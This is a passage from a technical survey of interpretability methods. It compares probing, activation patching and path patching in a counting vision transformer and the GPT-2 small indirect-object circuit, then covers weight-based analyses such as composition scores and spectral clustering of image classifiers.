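Putting the rectangle's activations into the corrupted run changed the answer from 1 to 2. Putting the activations of the corresponding empty tiles into the clean run changed it from 2 to 1. Both swaps worked only in early layers.

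They then patched the square, which is present in both images. In the middle layers, the square's activation from the two-object run changed the answer in the one-object run from 1 to 2, and the reverse swap changed it from 2 to 1, even though each patch replaced a square with a square. If the square's token had formed an AND with the other tokens, restoring it alone would not have changed the answer, and if it had formed an OR, breaking it alone would not have changed the answer. For this pair of images, then, the state of the square's token was enough to decide the answer.

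Finally, they patched the class token. This also changed the answer in both directions, but only in the last layers.

Huang and Chang also fitted linear probes to predict the count from a single token. They took one random object token, one random background token and the class token from each image. Chance accuracy was 10 per cent. The table shows the probe and patching results side by side.

| Token and test | Early layers | Middle layers | Last layers |
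|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle, patching | answer changes | no change | no change |
| Square, patching | no change | answer changes | no change |
| Object token, probe accuracy | low | rising, but imprecise | above 90% |
| Class token, patching | no change | no change | answer changes |
| Class token, probe accuracy | low | rises above 90% | above 90% |

Patching shows that the object tokens affect the answer in the middle layers, where probes decode the count from them poorly, and that the class token affects it only at the end. The probe results alone would suggest almost the opposite, that the count is in the class token from the middle layers on and in the object tokens at the end.

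### How large the mismatch is

Part of this mismatch follows from the network's design. The classifier reads only the class token after the last layer, so changing an object token after that layer cannot affect the answer, while swapping the class token there is bound to change it. Results from slightly earlier layers are more informative. With a clean image of four objects and a corrupted image of one, swapping in the activations of the remaining object had an effect at layers 6 to 8, counting from 0 to 11, but none from layer 9 on. After a swap at layer 9, the class token could still have read the new values in at least two layers.

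The mismatch in the middle layers may also be smaller than it looks, because the patching experiment only tests the difference between 1 and 2, while the probe has to pick the right count out of ten. If the square's activation only distinguished images with one object from images with more, swapping it could still change the answer between 1 and 2. But a probe could be at most 20 per cent accurate, since it would be right on every one-object image and on one in nine of the others. A probe trained only to tell one object from two would be a fairer comparison.

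The probes on object tokens also had little training data, about 750 images for vectors of 768 numbers. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the probes on the class token had equally little data and were accurate in the same layers.

Pairs with more objects suggest that the middle-layer object tokens encode more than whether there is more than one object, but less than an exact count.

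| Clean image | Corrupted image | Activations restored | Highest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle, 2 squares | Rectangle | Rectangle | 2 |
| Rectangle, 2 squares | Rectangle | Rectangle, 1 square | 2 |
| Rectangle, 2 squares | 2 squares | Both squares | 3 |
| Rectangle, 3 squares | Rectangle | Rectangle | 2 |
| Rectangle, 3 squares | Rectangle | Rectangle, 1 square | 3 |
| Rectangle, 3 squares | Rectangle | Rectangle, 2 squares | below 4 |

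In the third row, both images contain more than one object, yet the squares' activations still raised the answer from 2 to 3. In these examples and the main one, patching recovered the full count only when the two images differed by one object. Huang and Chang conclude that these tokens do contain count information, but that it is inaccurate. They report the same general pattern across all 20 pairs they patched.

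### Information moving between tokens

Huang and Chang suggest what they call a preliminary explanation. In the early layers, the answer depends on the object tokens. In the middle layers, attention carries information from the object tokens to the class token. The class token already holds a fairly good count by then, but it is still receiving new information, so changing it has little lasting effect. By the last layers the transfer is over, and the count in the object tokens no longer affects the answer.

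Some of this follows from the patching results and the architecture. The square has the same appearance and position in both images, so its token starts with the same vector. Any difference in that token in the middle layers must have come from elsewhere in the image through attention. The classifier reads only the class token, so information from the square's token must then have reached the class token to affect the answer.

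It is less clear why changing the class token in the middle layers does nothing. Later input from the object tokens may override the change, as Huang and Chang propose. Or the probe may be reading the count from directions that the network does not use, as the least-squares probes for birth years did. To separate these explanations, a researcher could swap the class token and stop it from reading the object tokens in later layers. If the answer then matched the swapped class token, the first explanation would be more likely.

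In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) blocked attention this way in two-layer transformers trained on nested brackets. To choose the right closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. Probes could read nesting depth from the residual stream, but on the harder versions of the task, removing the depth directions did not reduce accuracy. Blocking attention to the one matching bracket cut accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random connection cut it by about 1 point. Patching also identified this attention step as the important one, since restoring the activation at the closing bracket recovered nothing before the second layer's attention and everything after it.

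*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that blocking attention measures the damage from cutting a path, not whether the model normally uses that path, and so combines blocking with patching.

It is also unclear how the object and background tokens get the count in the last layers. They might get it from one another or from the class token. *FlowCut* (2025) argues that the class token in vision transformers gathers information from the whole image and relays it back to the other tokens. That would fit the counting network, where the count becomes readable in the class token first. But Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, found no need for a relay in a photograph classifier with the same architecture. When they applied the classifier's weights to each image token in the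 last layer, the correct class ranked first for 60.73 per cent of tokens. Blocking attention between image tokens reduced this to 0.12 per cent, while blocking attention between the image tokens and the class token left it unchanged. Counting may work differently, but the same test would be easy to run on the counting network.

### What the swapped activation carries

Even a clear patching result shows only that an activation matters for the difference between the two inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of swapping activations between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". This can reveal the parts of a model that identify the leader, but not the parts that represent that the answer should be a country, because those do the same thing in both runs.

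A contrast can also vary more than the researcher intends. In the counting examples above, the image with more objects always has more black tiles. In the main pair, one image has four black tiles and the other has one. The square's activation might therefore carry information about the black area instead of the number of objects. The network as a whole must distinguish the two, since it counts mixtures of squares and rectangles perfectly, but an intermediate token doesn't have to. Comparing one rectangle with three separate squares would change the count and keep the area fixed.

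The patched runs also combine tokens that may never occur together in normal running. In the middle layers, the square's token comes from a two-object image while all the other tokens come from a one-object image. The network's response shows that it is sensitive to the square's token, but does not necessarily show how it combines tokens from the same image.

### One checkpoint and simple images

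Huang and Chang's results all come from one trained copy of one network, and the images are much simpler than photographs. In *Counting Circuits*, Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) warn that a linear probe can exceed 99 per cent accuracy on synthetic counting images before the model has processed the image at all. This is less of a problem for Huang and Chang, whose probes see one token at a time and score poorly in the early layers.

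Better evidence suggests that the shift from image tokens to the token that produces the answer is general. Che and colleagues patched 100 pairs of dot images in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a much larger model that takes both images and text. The images in each pair had different numbers of dots but the same layout. Swapping the image tokens strongly affected the answer until about layer 15. The effect then fell sharply, and the last token of the prompt became more important, peaking at layer 23. *Getting to the Point* (2026) also found that swapping image tokens changed the counts of vision-language models in earlier layers but not in the final ones.

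The order in which the tokens become readable seems to vary more between networks. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) used linear probes to predict a photograph's category from the tokens of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. In the middle layers, probes were less accurate on the class token than on ordinary image tokens, and the class token overtook them only in the final layers. In the counting network, the class token was ahead by the middle layers.

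## One GPT-2 circuit found by intervention and then in the weights

Patching showed which tokens and layers held the counting network's answer, but not which attention heads moved it between them. Researchers have identified the heads involved in a well-studied circuit in GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI released in 2019 that has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. They first traced the circuit by intervention and later looked for the same heads in the weights, so it allows a fairly direct comparison of the two approaches.

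The task is to supply the next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the recipient, rather than John, the giver. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, filled 15 templates like this one with random names, places and objects. They scored the model by subtracting the giver's logit from the recipient's. Across 100,000 sentences, this difference averaged 3.56, and the recipient's logit was higher 99.3 per cent of the time.

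A model can solve the task by collecting the names in the sentence, discarding any name that appears twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues argue that GPT-2 small does roughly this, using 26 attention heads.

### Patching one path at a time

When ordinary patching swaps a head's output, later heads respond to the change, so the effect on the answer mixes the head's own contribution with their responses. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate the two. For every sentence, the method needs a counterpart with the same grammar but three different names, all unrelated to the originals.

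To test whether head A affects a chosen receiver, such as an input to a later head, they did the following:

1. Run the original sentence and its counterpart, and store the output of every head.
2. Run the original sentence again, giving A its output from the counterpart and holding all other heads at their original outputs. The MLPs recompute as usual.
3. Save the value that the receiver would take in this run.
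4. Run the original sentence once more with only the receiver set to the saved value, let everything after it recompute, and measure the change in the logit difference.

If the receiver is the final residual stream, the result is A's direct effect on the answer.

A made-up network with two heads shows the difference between ordinary patching and path patching. Head A writes a number *a*, head B writes ReLU(2 − *a*), and the output is their sum. On the original input, *a* is 2, so B writes 0 and the output is 2. On the counterpart input, *a* is 0. Ordinary patching sets A to 0, which raises B to 2, so the output stays at 2 and A appears to have no effect. Path patching from A to the output holds B at 0, so the output falls to 0, revealing A's contribution.

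### From the answer back to the repeated name

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, starting with the heads that affect it directly. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer number, then head number, both counted from 0) sharply lowered the logit difference. These heads gave the recipient's name an average of 59 per cent of their attention from the last token, which suggested that they copy whatever name they attend to.

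To test this, the researchers passed the representations of many names through each head's weights and converted the results to logits. The original name was among the top five words more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. They called these three heads name movers. Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, also attend to names but make them less likely.

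The researchers next investigated why the name movers attend to Mary and not to John. An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each available position to determine where to attend, then copies a value from the positions it attends to. The name movers' values seemed only to carry the names. Mary's key probably contains little about the task, because it comes from early in the sentence, before any name has repeated. The researchers therefore traced the queries.

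Four heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) strongly affected the answer through the name movers' queries. When the researchers patched all four paths, the name movers attended more to John's first mention and less to Mary. The four heads, called inhibition heads, operate at the last token and mostly attend to John's second mention.

The inhibition heads' output could reduce the name movers' attention to the word "John", or to the position where John first appeared. To separate these signals, Wang and colleagues replaced the inhibition heads' outputs with their outputs on altered sentences. For example, replacing both names with random ones keeps the position information but removes the name information. The table shows the logit difference after each patch.

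| Information about the giver's name | Correct position | Inverted position |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The two signals nearly add up:

logit difference ≈ 2.31*P* + 0.99*T*

*P* is 1 when the position information is correct and −1 when it is inverted. *T* is 1, 0 or −1 when the information about the name is correct, random or inverted. Position matters more than twice as much as the name, so the inhibition heads mostly pass on a position in the sentence.

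The inhibition heads must get this pointer from other heads, because they attend to the second mention of John and not to the first. Path patching into their values found four such heads. Two of these, the duplicate-token heads, attend from the second mention to the first. The other two, the induction heads, attend from the second mention to the token just after the first. Earlier work had found that induction heads continue repeated patterns, making "B" more likely after "A B ... A". In this circuit, their output serves as a position signal. They depend on previous-token heads, which record the preceding token at each position. Path patching into the inhibition heads' keys showed smaller effects from one more duplicate-token head and two more induction heads.

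| Group | Heads | Where they operate | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | last token | copy the recipient's name to the output |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | last token | lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | last token | steer the name movers away from the giver |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | giver's second mention | signal where the first mention was |
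| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | giver's second mention | give the same signal by another route |
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | token after the first mention | record the preceding token |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | last token | compensate when the name movers are missing |

The search required a lot of prior knowledge. The researchers had to choose the task, write templates with every name in a known position, design a counterpart that removed the repetition but kept the grammar, and choose a score. They also used judgement to decide which input of a head to follow, and recognised the induction heads from their attention patterns.

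The circuit also leaves out the MLPs, which stay intact in all the tests. Removing any single MLP after the first had little effect, but removing all of them after the first pushed the logit difference to −1.1, so the wrong name scored higher than the right one. The 26 heads cannot do the task without the MLPs, and the circuit does not explain what the MLPs contribute.

### How much of the behaviour the circuit explains

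To run the circuit on its own, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with an average over counterpart sentences from the same template. The average preserves whatever is constant across those sentences, such as the fact that a head is outputting some name, which setting the head to zero would also remove. The circuit's logit difference came within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, a faithfulness of 87 per cent.

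That figure is weak evidence that the list of heads is complete. A smaller circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative name movers, came within 0.1 of the full model. If two groups of heads can each do the same job, a circuit that contains only one group can still be faithful.

Their completeness test therefore removes the same heads from both the circuit and the model. If *F* is the average logit difference, *C* the circuit, *M* the model and *K* the removed heads, then the incompleteness for that choice is

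|*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)|

The incompleteness was small when *K* was a random set or a whole group from the table. But a search that added heads to *K* one at a time to increase the incompleteness found sets where it reached 3.09. These sets mixed heads from several groups, and the researchers could not say what was missing.

The account predicted a new failure. If the model relies on repetition to rule out the giver, repeating the recipient's name should cause errors. Wang and colleagues added sentences that repeated the recipient's name, such as "Mary had a good day", and the model gave the giver's name a higher probability than the recipient's 23 per cent of the time. When the added sentence repeated the giver's name instead, this happened only 0.4 per cent of the time. They concede that someone could have thought of the test without knowing the circuit, but the result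 is still evidence that the model relies on repetition.

### Backup heads

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. They repeated the path patching with the name movers gone and found that other heads now had large direct effects on the answer. The eight backups in the table are the heads that passed a cutoff in this second search and did not belong to another group.

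Path patching found the original name movers despite this compensation because it holds the other heads fixed. In the two-head example, A is the name mover and B is its backup. Removing either alone leaves the output at 2, so single ablations miss both.

The real backups are less uniform than B. Four behave much like name movers, with smaller effects. Two attend equally to both names, one attends more to the giver, and one attends to the giver's second mention and writes against that name. The negative name movers also contribute to the repair, because after the removal they lower the correct answer's score less, and head 10.7 begins to raise it. Wang and colleagues suggest that the redundancy comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network, but they did not test this.

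Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, turned the search for backups into a general procedure. An analyst first supplies the main heads. The method then removes each remaining head twice, once from the intact model and once from the model without the main heads, and ranks the heads by how much their effect grows:

score of a head = effect after the main heads are gone − effect in the intact model

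In the two-head example, removing B has no effect on the output if A is intact, but changes it by 2 if A has already been removed. Removing an irrelevant head has no effect in either case.

To measure an effect, the method looks at the logits of all the words in the vocabulary, so it doesn't need to know the right answer. If removing a head changes the logit of word *i* by *v*_i, and the intact model gives that word probability *p*_i, the effect is

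Σ *p*_i (*v*_i − *v̄*)²

averaged over prompts, where *v̄* is the average change weighted by *p*_i. Subtracting *v̄* makes sense because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the model's predictions unchanged.

Gong and colleagues first confirmed how strong the redundancy is. The table compares the drop in the logit difference from removing several heads at once with the sum of the drops from removing each one alone. The intact model's average logit difference on their prompts was 2.57.

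| Heads removed | Sum of separate drops | Drop when removed together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

They then took the three name movers as the main heads and ranked the other 141. A randomly chosen backup from Wang and colleagues' list outranked a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time. Ranking by single ablation in the intact model gave only 60 per cent, and ranking by effect after the removal, without subtracting the earlier effect, gave 76 per cent. As a control, they removed other sets of three heads at similar depths whose removal did similar damage. The figure fell to about 40 per cent, so the ranking depends on which heads are missing and not just on how much their removal damages the model.

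Part of the growth could be an artefact of rescaling. GPT-2 rescales the residual stream before each component reads it, so removing heads can change the influence of those that remain. When Gong and colleagues held the rescaling fixed, the listed backups kept about 80 per cent of their growth and stood out more clearly.

The main test was whether the new heads complete the circuit. Removing the name movers lowers the logit difference in both the full model and the circuit, and incompleteness here is the gap between the two drops. This measure is narrower than that of Wang and colleagues, who searched over many sets of heads.

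| Circuit | Incompleteness |
|---|---|
| Without backups | 0.47 |
| With 8 random heads added | 0.50 |
| The documented circuit | 0.30 |
| With the top 8 heads from conditional co-ablation | 0.24 |
| With the 8 heads that have the largest effect after the removal | 0.18 |

Adding eight heads reduced the gap from 0.47 to 0.24, slightly better than the documented circuit. But only four of the eight are on Wang and colleagues' list, and a cruder selection reduced the gap further, so a smaller gap does not show that a method found the right heads.

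Other tests are more informative. After removing the name movers, Gong and colleagues froze the selected heads at their original outputs so that these heads could not respond to the removal. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the listed backups and 0.27 for random heads. The selected heads therefore do some of the repair, and some of those missing from the original list may be real backups. In another test, they removed the selected heads together with the name movers and compared the result with removing the listed backups. The results differed by 0.99 logits on average, not far below the 1.24 for random heads, so the two sets are only roughly interchangeable.

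Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can get the same score as an irrelevant head from any method that uses only each head's own activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model. Other evidence can still reveal it. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output varies with the name movers' output scored 93 per cent at identifying the listed backups, and ranking them by attention from the last token to the recipient scored 96 per cent. Neither ranking requires removing anything, but the researcher must know the name movers or their typical behaviour.

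Evidence beyond this circuit is weaker. In 12 further tests on GPT-2 small, covering four groups of heads, the score agreed with measured repair in 11, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The analyst must also choose the main heads.

### A score for how strongly two heads connect

We can start from the weights by checking whether a later head reads the directions that an earlier head writes. This check uses two matrices from each head. The output-value (OV) matrix turns a vector at an attended position into what the head writes. The query-key (QK) matrix determines how strongly the head attends from one position to another.

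The composition score, which Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2021, compares the matrix of an earlier head, *W*₁, with that of a later head, *W*₂:

score = ‖*W*₁*W*₂‖ / (‖*W*₁‖ × ‖*W*₂‖)

The double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For a connection from an inhibition head to a name mover's query, *W*₁ is the inhibition head's OV matrix and *W*₂ is the name mover's QK matrix. The score is 0 if the later head reads nothing that the earlier one writes.

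Suppose the residual stream has only two directions. The earlier head multiplies the first by 3 and the second by 1. The later head ignores the first and multiplies the second by 2:

*W*₁ = [3 0; 0 1], *W*₂ = [0 0; 0 2], *W*₁*W*₂ = [0 0; 0 2]

Semicolons separate the rows. The norms are √10 (about 3.16) for *W*₁ and 2 for both *W*₂ and the product, so the score is 2/(3.16 × 2), or about 0.32.

If the earlier head instead multiplied both directions by 1, the product would be exactly the same, so the later head would receive the same signal, but the score would rise to 2/(1.41 × 2), or about 0.71. The score changes only because the earlier head writes something different in a direction that the later head doesn't read. Real heads write many things that are read by many later components, which makes their scores hard to compare.

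Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, found this problem in GPT-2 small. Heads that Wang and colleagues had shown to interact did not reliably score higher than random heads. The solution was to split each matrix by singular value decomposition, which writes it as a sum of pieces that each read one direction and write one direction:

*W* = Σ *s*_i *u*_i *v*_iᵀ

Here *u*_i is the direction that piece *i* reads, *v*_i is the direction it writes, and *s*_i is its strength. The reading directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the writing directions. In the two-direction example, the first version of *W*₁ splits into two pieces, with strengths 3 and 1. Scoring them separately against *W*₂ gives 0 for the first and 1 for the second, which makes the connection clear.

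The square of the whole head's score is the average of its pieces' squared scores, weighted by *s*_i². A head in GPT-2 small has 64 pieces. If they are equally strong, and one scores 0.5 while the rest score 0.1, the whole head scores about 0.117, compared with 0.1 without the piece that scores 0.5. Small differences in the other 63 pieces could easily hide the connection.

### What the weights show about the circuit

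The split scores were much clearer. Merullo and colleagues compared each inhibition head with name mover 9.9 and found that one piece of the head usually scored far higher than the rest. The highest-scoring piece of head 8.6 was five standard deviations above that head's average. Duplicate-token head 3.0 similarly connected to the inhibition heads through two of its pieces. But the method did not clearly show the connection between previous-token head 4.11 and induction head 5.5, which path patching had identified.

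To check that the pieces matter in a running model, the researchers measured how much more attention name mover 9.9 gives to the recipient than to the giver's first mention. Removing the best-connected piece from one inhibition head generally reduced this difference by 7 to 14 per cent, but had little effect in head 7.3. Keeping only the best-connected piece of each inhibition head reduced the difference from about 0.7 to 0.3, while keeping only the strongest piece of each reduced it to 0.04, so the pieces that matter for this task are not the strongest ones.

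They also replaced the output of head 8.10 with a vector along the direction that the head's best-connected piece writes. Depending on which way they pushed along that direction, the name mover avoided either the first or the second name in the sentence, regardless of which name was correct. Wang and colleagues had inferred a position signal from patched sentences, and the weights provided a single direction that carries it.

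The same directions affected another task, in which the model reads a shopping list, then the same list with one item missing, and must supply that item. Merullo and colleagues raised accuracy on three-item lists from 64 to 86 per cent by setting three inhibition pieces according to the position of the right answer. This is not a practical fix, because they had to know that position already, but it shows that the mechanism is not specific to sentences about givers and recipients.

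These experiments began with pairs of heads that earlier work had linked. In an appendix, the researchers tried something closer to a search. Without running the model, they scored one piece of inhibition head 7.9 (number 6, counting from 0) against the heads before and after it. Scores from whole matrices were noisy again, but when the matrices were split into pieces, heads from Wang and colleagues' circuit stood out enough for the researchers to claim that the weights reveal "almost the full IOI circuit" (IOI stands for indirect object identification).

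In the appendix, the researchers judge this result qualitatively, by which heads stand out on a plot, and do not count how many of the 26 the score recovers. Their search also relied on earlier findings, since they knew from intervention that 7.9 was an inhibition head and used the published circuit to recognise the others. They write that "we can not yet identify function directly from the weights".

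The researchers ran a second search, for anything that connects strongly to the QK matrix of name mover 9.9. A piece of head 8.3, which is not in the circuit, scored highest. Removing that piece changed the attention difference on the name task by less than 0.01, so the model hardly uses this strong connection for the task.

They used the weights to decide where to look, but they had to run the model to find out what head 8.3 does. They read web text on which the head was active and guessed that it attends to plausible continuations. In sentences such as "I saw the book. I am reading the", it gave the noun about 35 per cent of its attention when the noun suited the verb and about 5 per cent when it did not. Pushing activations along the piece's direction raised head 9.9's attention to the relevant word from 9 to 12 per cent on average, but the results were inconsistent across examples.

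Many newer language models rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on their positions, so no single QK matrix describes a head. Merullo and colleagues therefore could not compute their scores for connections through queries and keys in these models.

### Adding prompts to the weight directions

Later methods also use directions from the weights, but run the model to find which ones it uses on a given prompt. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, split each head's QK matrix into 64 pieces and calculated how much each piece adds to the attention score between two tokens. They discarded the largest set of pieces whose contributions add up to zero or less. Usually 20 or fewer pieces remained, and often only two or three. They then checked which earlier heads had written along the remaining directions.

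The trace needs one forward pass per prompt and no counterpart sentence. Franco and Crovella found that the relevant pieces depend on the input, which a score computed from the weights alone cannot show. They traced only heads that put more than half their attention on one token, so the trace can miss heads with more diffuse attention.

*Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) relies much more on the task. It again uses singular value decomposition to find the directions, this time for both heads and MLPs, but then trains a mask that gives each direction a value between 0 and 1. The mask is trained to reproduce the original model's predictions on task prompts with as few directions as possible. During training, activations from corrupted prompts replace the masked-out part.

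On the name task, the mask kept about 9 per cent of the directions, and accuracy fell from 79 to 70 per cent. The kept directions suggest that a single head can have several functions. In name mover 9.6, one direction gives positive values to names and negative values to words such as "went" and "gave", another responds to names in general, and a third responds almost only to the first token of the text. These descriptions are based on activations, and Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established what each direction causes.

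In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) build a graph of the whole model from one forward pass, with no patching or training. They treat the output of every attention head and MLP as a weighted sum of stored or copied vectors. In a head, the weights are its attention to each position, and in an MLP, they are the activations of its units. With these weights fixed at their values on the prompt, the contributions add up. The method starts with the logit of a chosen word and divides it among the components that contributed to it. It then divides each component's share among the components that fed it, and continues back to the input tokens. At a head, it follows the query, key and value separately.

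The researchers tested the graph on 100 prompts by starting from heads in the known circuit and ranking the earlier heads that fed them. Inhibition heads appeared among the inputs to the name movers' queries every time, with a median rank of 1. They appeared among the inputs to the name movers' keys only 48 per cent of the time, with a median rank of 10. The graph therefore shows which input a connection uses as well as which heads it joins.

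However, these rankings leave out layer 0, whose components received a lot of credit on every prompt. To show that this credit had nothing to do with the task, Chen and colleagues had to use the sentences with three unrelated names again. On these sentences, credit to heads in the known circuit became much rarer, while credit to layer 0 hardly changed. Without this comparison, a large contribution could be something the model adds to every prompt. Leaving out layer 0 also means that the ranking tests only one of the three duplicate-token heads, since 0.1 and 0.10 are in that layer.

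The methods differ in what the researcher has to supply:

| Method | Runs the model? | Needs task prompts? | Needs contrasting prompts? | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path patching | many times | yes | yes | a score for the answer |
| Composition score | no | no | no | a known head or piece |
| Tracing by Franco and Crovella | once per prompt | a prompt to explain | no | a head and two tokens |
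| Masks by Ahmad and colleagues | during training | yes | yes | the model's own predictions |
| Lookup graph | once per prompt | a prompt to explain | only to discount constant contributions | a target word or head |

### The same connections by each route

Path patching, the composition score and the lookup graph cover enough of the same connections to be compared directly. The percentage in the last column is how often the expected group appeared among the inputs.

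| Connection | Path patching | Composition score after splitting | Lookup graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inhibition heads to name movers' queries | found | usually one clear piece per head | 100%, median rank 1 |
| Duplicate-token heads to inhibition heads' values | found | two clear pieces of head 3.0 | 95%, median rank 1 |
| Previous-token heads to induction heads' keys | found | no clear signal | 98%, median rank 3 |
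| Head 8.3 to name mover 9.9's query | not in the circuit | highest score of any head | not tested |

The weights clearly contain traces of the circuit. The agreement in the first two rows would be surprising if the composition score measured only noise, and the separate experiments with single directions also support this conclusion. The evidence is weaker that someone could find the circuit from the weights alone, because the researchers already knew the circuit when they chose the pairs in those rows.

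The connection in the third row may be missing for several reasons. Merullo and colleagues examined only one such pair, and the signal may be spread over many pieces. An MLP could also transform the signal between the two heads. The composition score multiplies the heads' matrices directly, which leaves out anything between them, whereas path patching lets the MLPs recompute.

Wang and colleagues had no reason to include head 8.3 in their circuit, since it barely affects the name task. A search of the weights can find such a head because it isn't tied to one task, but it returns connections for everything the model has learned, with no indication of which task each one serves.

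The intervention and weight analyses were not fully separate. Wang and colleagues used the weights to confirm that name movers copy names, and Merullo and colleagues took both their starting points and their labels from interventions. A stricter test of the weights would score every piece of every head against all later heads and compare the results with a null model before anyone consults the published circuit. It would then count how many of the circuit's 26 heads appear among the strongest connections.

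Such a test could be especially useful for backup heads. A head's weights are the same whether it is dormant or active, so if a backup reads the same inhibition signal as the name movers, the composition score could reveal this without ablation. Showing that the backup takes over would still require removing the name movers.

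## Image classifiers divided into groups by their weights

The searches through GPT-2's weights started from heads whose roles researchers already knew. Researchers can also divide a whole network into groups by its weights and only afterwards ask what each group does. Two early papers tried this on image classifiers. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) looked for groups of neurons with strong connections to one another and weak connections to the rest of the network. This step uses no images. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) then tested whether the groups do separate jobs.

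### The weight graph and the normalised cut

Filan and colleagues represent the network as an undirected graph. Each neuron is a node, including the input pixels and the outputs. Edges connect neurons in neighbouring layers, and the strength of each edge is the absolute value of the weight between its two neurons. The graph does not include the biases.

Convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, need a slightly different graph. Its nodes are channels, each applying one filter at every place in the image. The strength of an edge is the sum of the absolute values of the weights connecting one channel to another. The graph leaves out the input and the final layers.

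To score a division into groups, Filan and colleagues use the normalised cut, or n-cut:

n-cut = Σ (edge strength leaving group *i* / total edge strength attached to group *i*)

The total counts an edge inside the group twice, once for each end. A low n-cut means that the groups are well separated.

Suppose a tiny network has inputs *a* and *c* and outputs *b* and *d*, with these edge strengths:

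| | *b* | *d* |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| *c* | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The natural groups are {*a*, *b*} and {*c*, *d*}. The edges between them add up to 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. The total attached to the first group is 2 × 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1, and the total attached to the second is 2 × 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.9, so

n-cut = 0.3/2.1 + 0.3/1.9 ≈ 0.30

The n-cut divided by the number of groups is the probability that a randomly chosen edge leaves its group. The group is chosen at random first, then one of the edge ends attached to it, with probability proportional to the edge's strength. Here the probability is 0.30/2, or 15 per cent.

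### Spectral clustering

Finding the division with the lowest n-cut is impractical for a large network, so Filan and colleagues use spectral clustering, which finds a good division without trying them all. It gives each neuron *i* a number *u*_i, chosen so that strongly connected neurons get similar numbers. This means making the following ratio small:

λ = Σ *A*_ij (*u*_i − *u*_j)² / Σ *d*_i *u*_i²

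The top sum runs over pairs of neurons. *A*_ij is the strength of the edge between neurons *i* and *j*, and *d*_i is the total strength of neuron *i*'s edges. The procedure has four steps:

1. Put the edge strengths into a matrix *A* and the totals *d*_i on the diagonal of a matrix *D*.
2. Solve (*D* − *A*)*u* = λ*Du*, and keep the *k* solutions with the smallest λ, where *k* is the chosen number of groups.
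3. Treat each neuron's *k* numbers, one from each solution, as the coordinates of a point.
4. Group the points with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of *k* centres, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes.

In the four-neuron graph, the first solution assigns every neuron the same number and has λ = 0. The second has λ ≈ 0.296 and assigns 1 to *a*, 0.90 to *b*, −1 to *c* and −1.11 to *d*, so k-means groups *a* with *b* and *c* with *d*. No division into two groups can have an n-cut below the sum of the two λs, about 0.296, so this division's n-cut of 0.301 is close to the lowest possible.

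### Shuffling the weights

Uneven weights alone can produce a low n-cut, because some division will happen to avoid the strong edges. Filan and colleagues therefore compared each trained network with 50 copies in which they had randomly shuffled the weights within each layer. Shuffling changes which neurons the weights connect but preserves the layers, so the comparison also accounts for the layered layout, which can make even a random network look modular.

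One shuffle of the four-neuron graph gives these strengths:

| | *b* | *d* |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| *c* | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The best division is still {*a*, *b*} and {*c*, *d*}, but the edges it cuts now have a total strength of 0.9, so its n-cut is 0.9/2.7 + 0.9/1.3 ≈ 1.03. The original graph is not unusual, however, because eight of the 24 ways to arrange its four weights give an n-cut of 0.30. The other 16 give at least 1.03. Since a third of all shuffles are as clusterable as the original, a graph this small could never pass the test.

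Unlike the null model behind the modularity score, the shuffle does not preserve each neuron's total edge strength. In the example, *a* and *c* each start with a total of 1.0, but after the shuffle *a* has 1.7 and *c* has 0.3. A difference between a trained network and its shuffled versions may therefore partly reflect how evenly the trained network spreads strength over its neurons.

### Which networks passed the test

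Filan and colleagues divided every network into 12 groups. They first trained MLPs with four hidden layers of 256 neurons on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. They measured each network before and after pruning, which removed 90 per cent of the weights. They also trained versions with dropout, an L1 penalty on the absolute sizes of the weights, or an L2 penalty on their squares. They then trained small convolutional networks on the same images, and VGGs, a deeper kind of convolutional network, on the small photographs of CIFAR-10.

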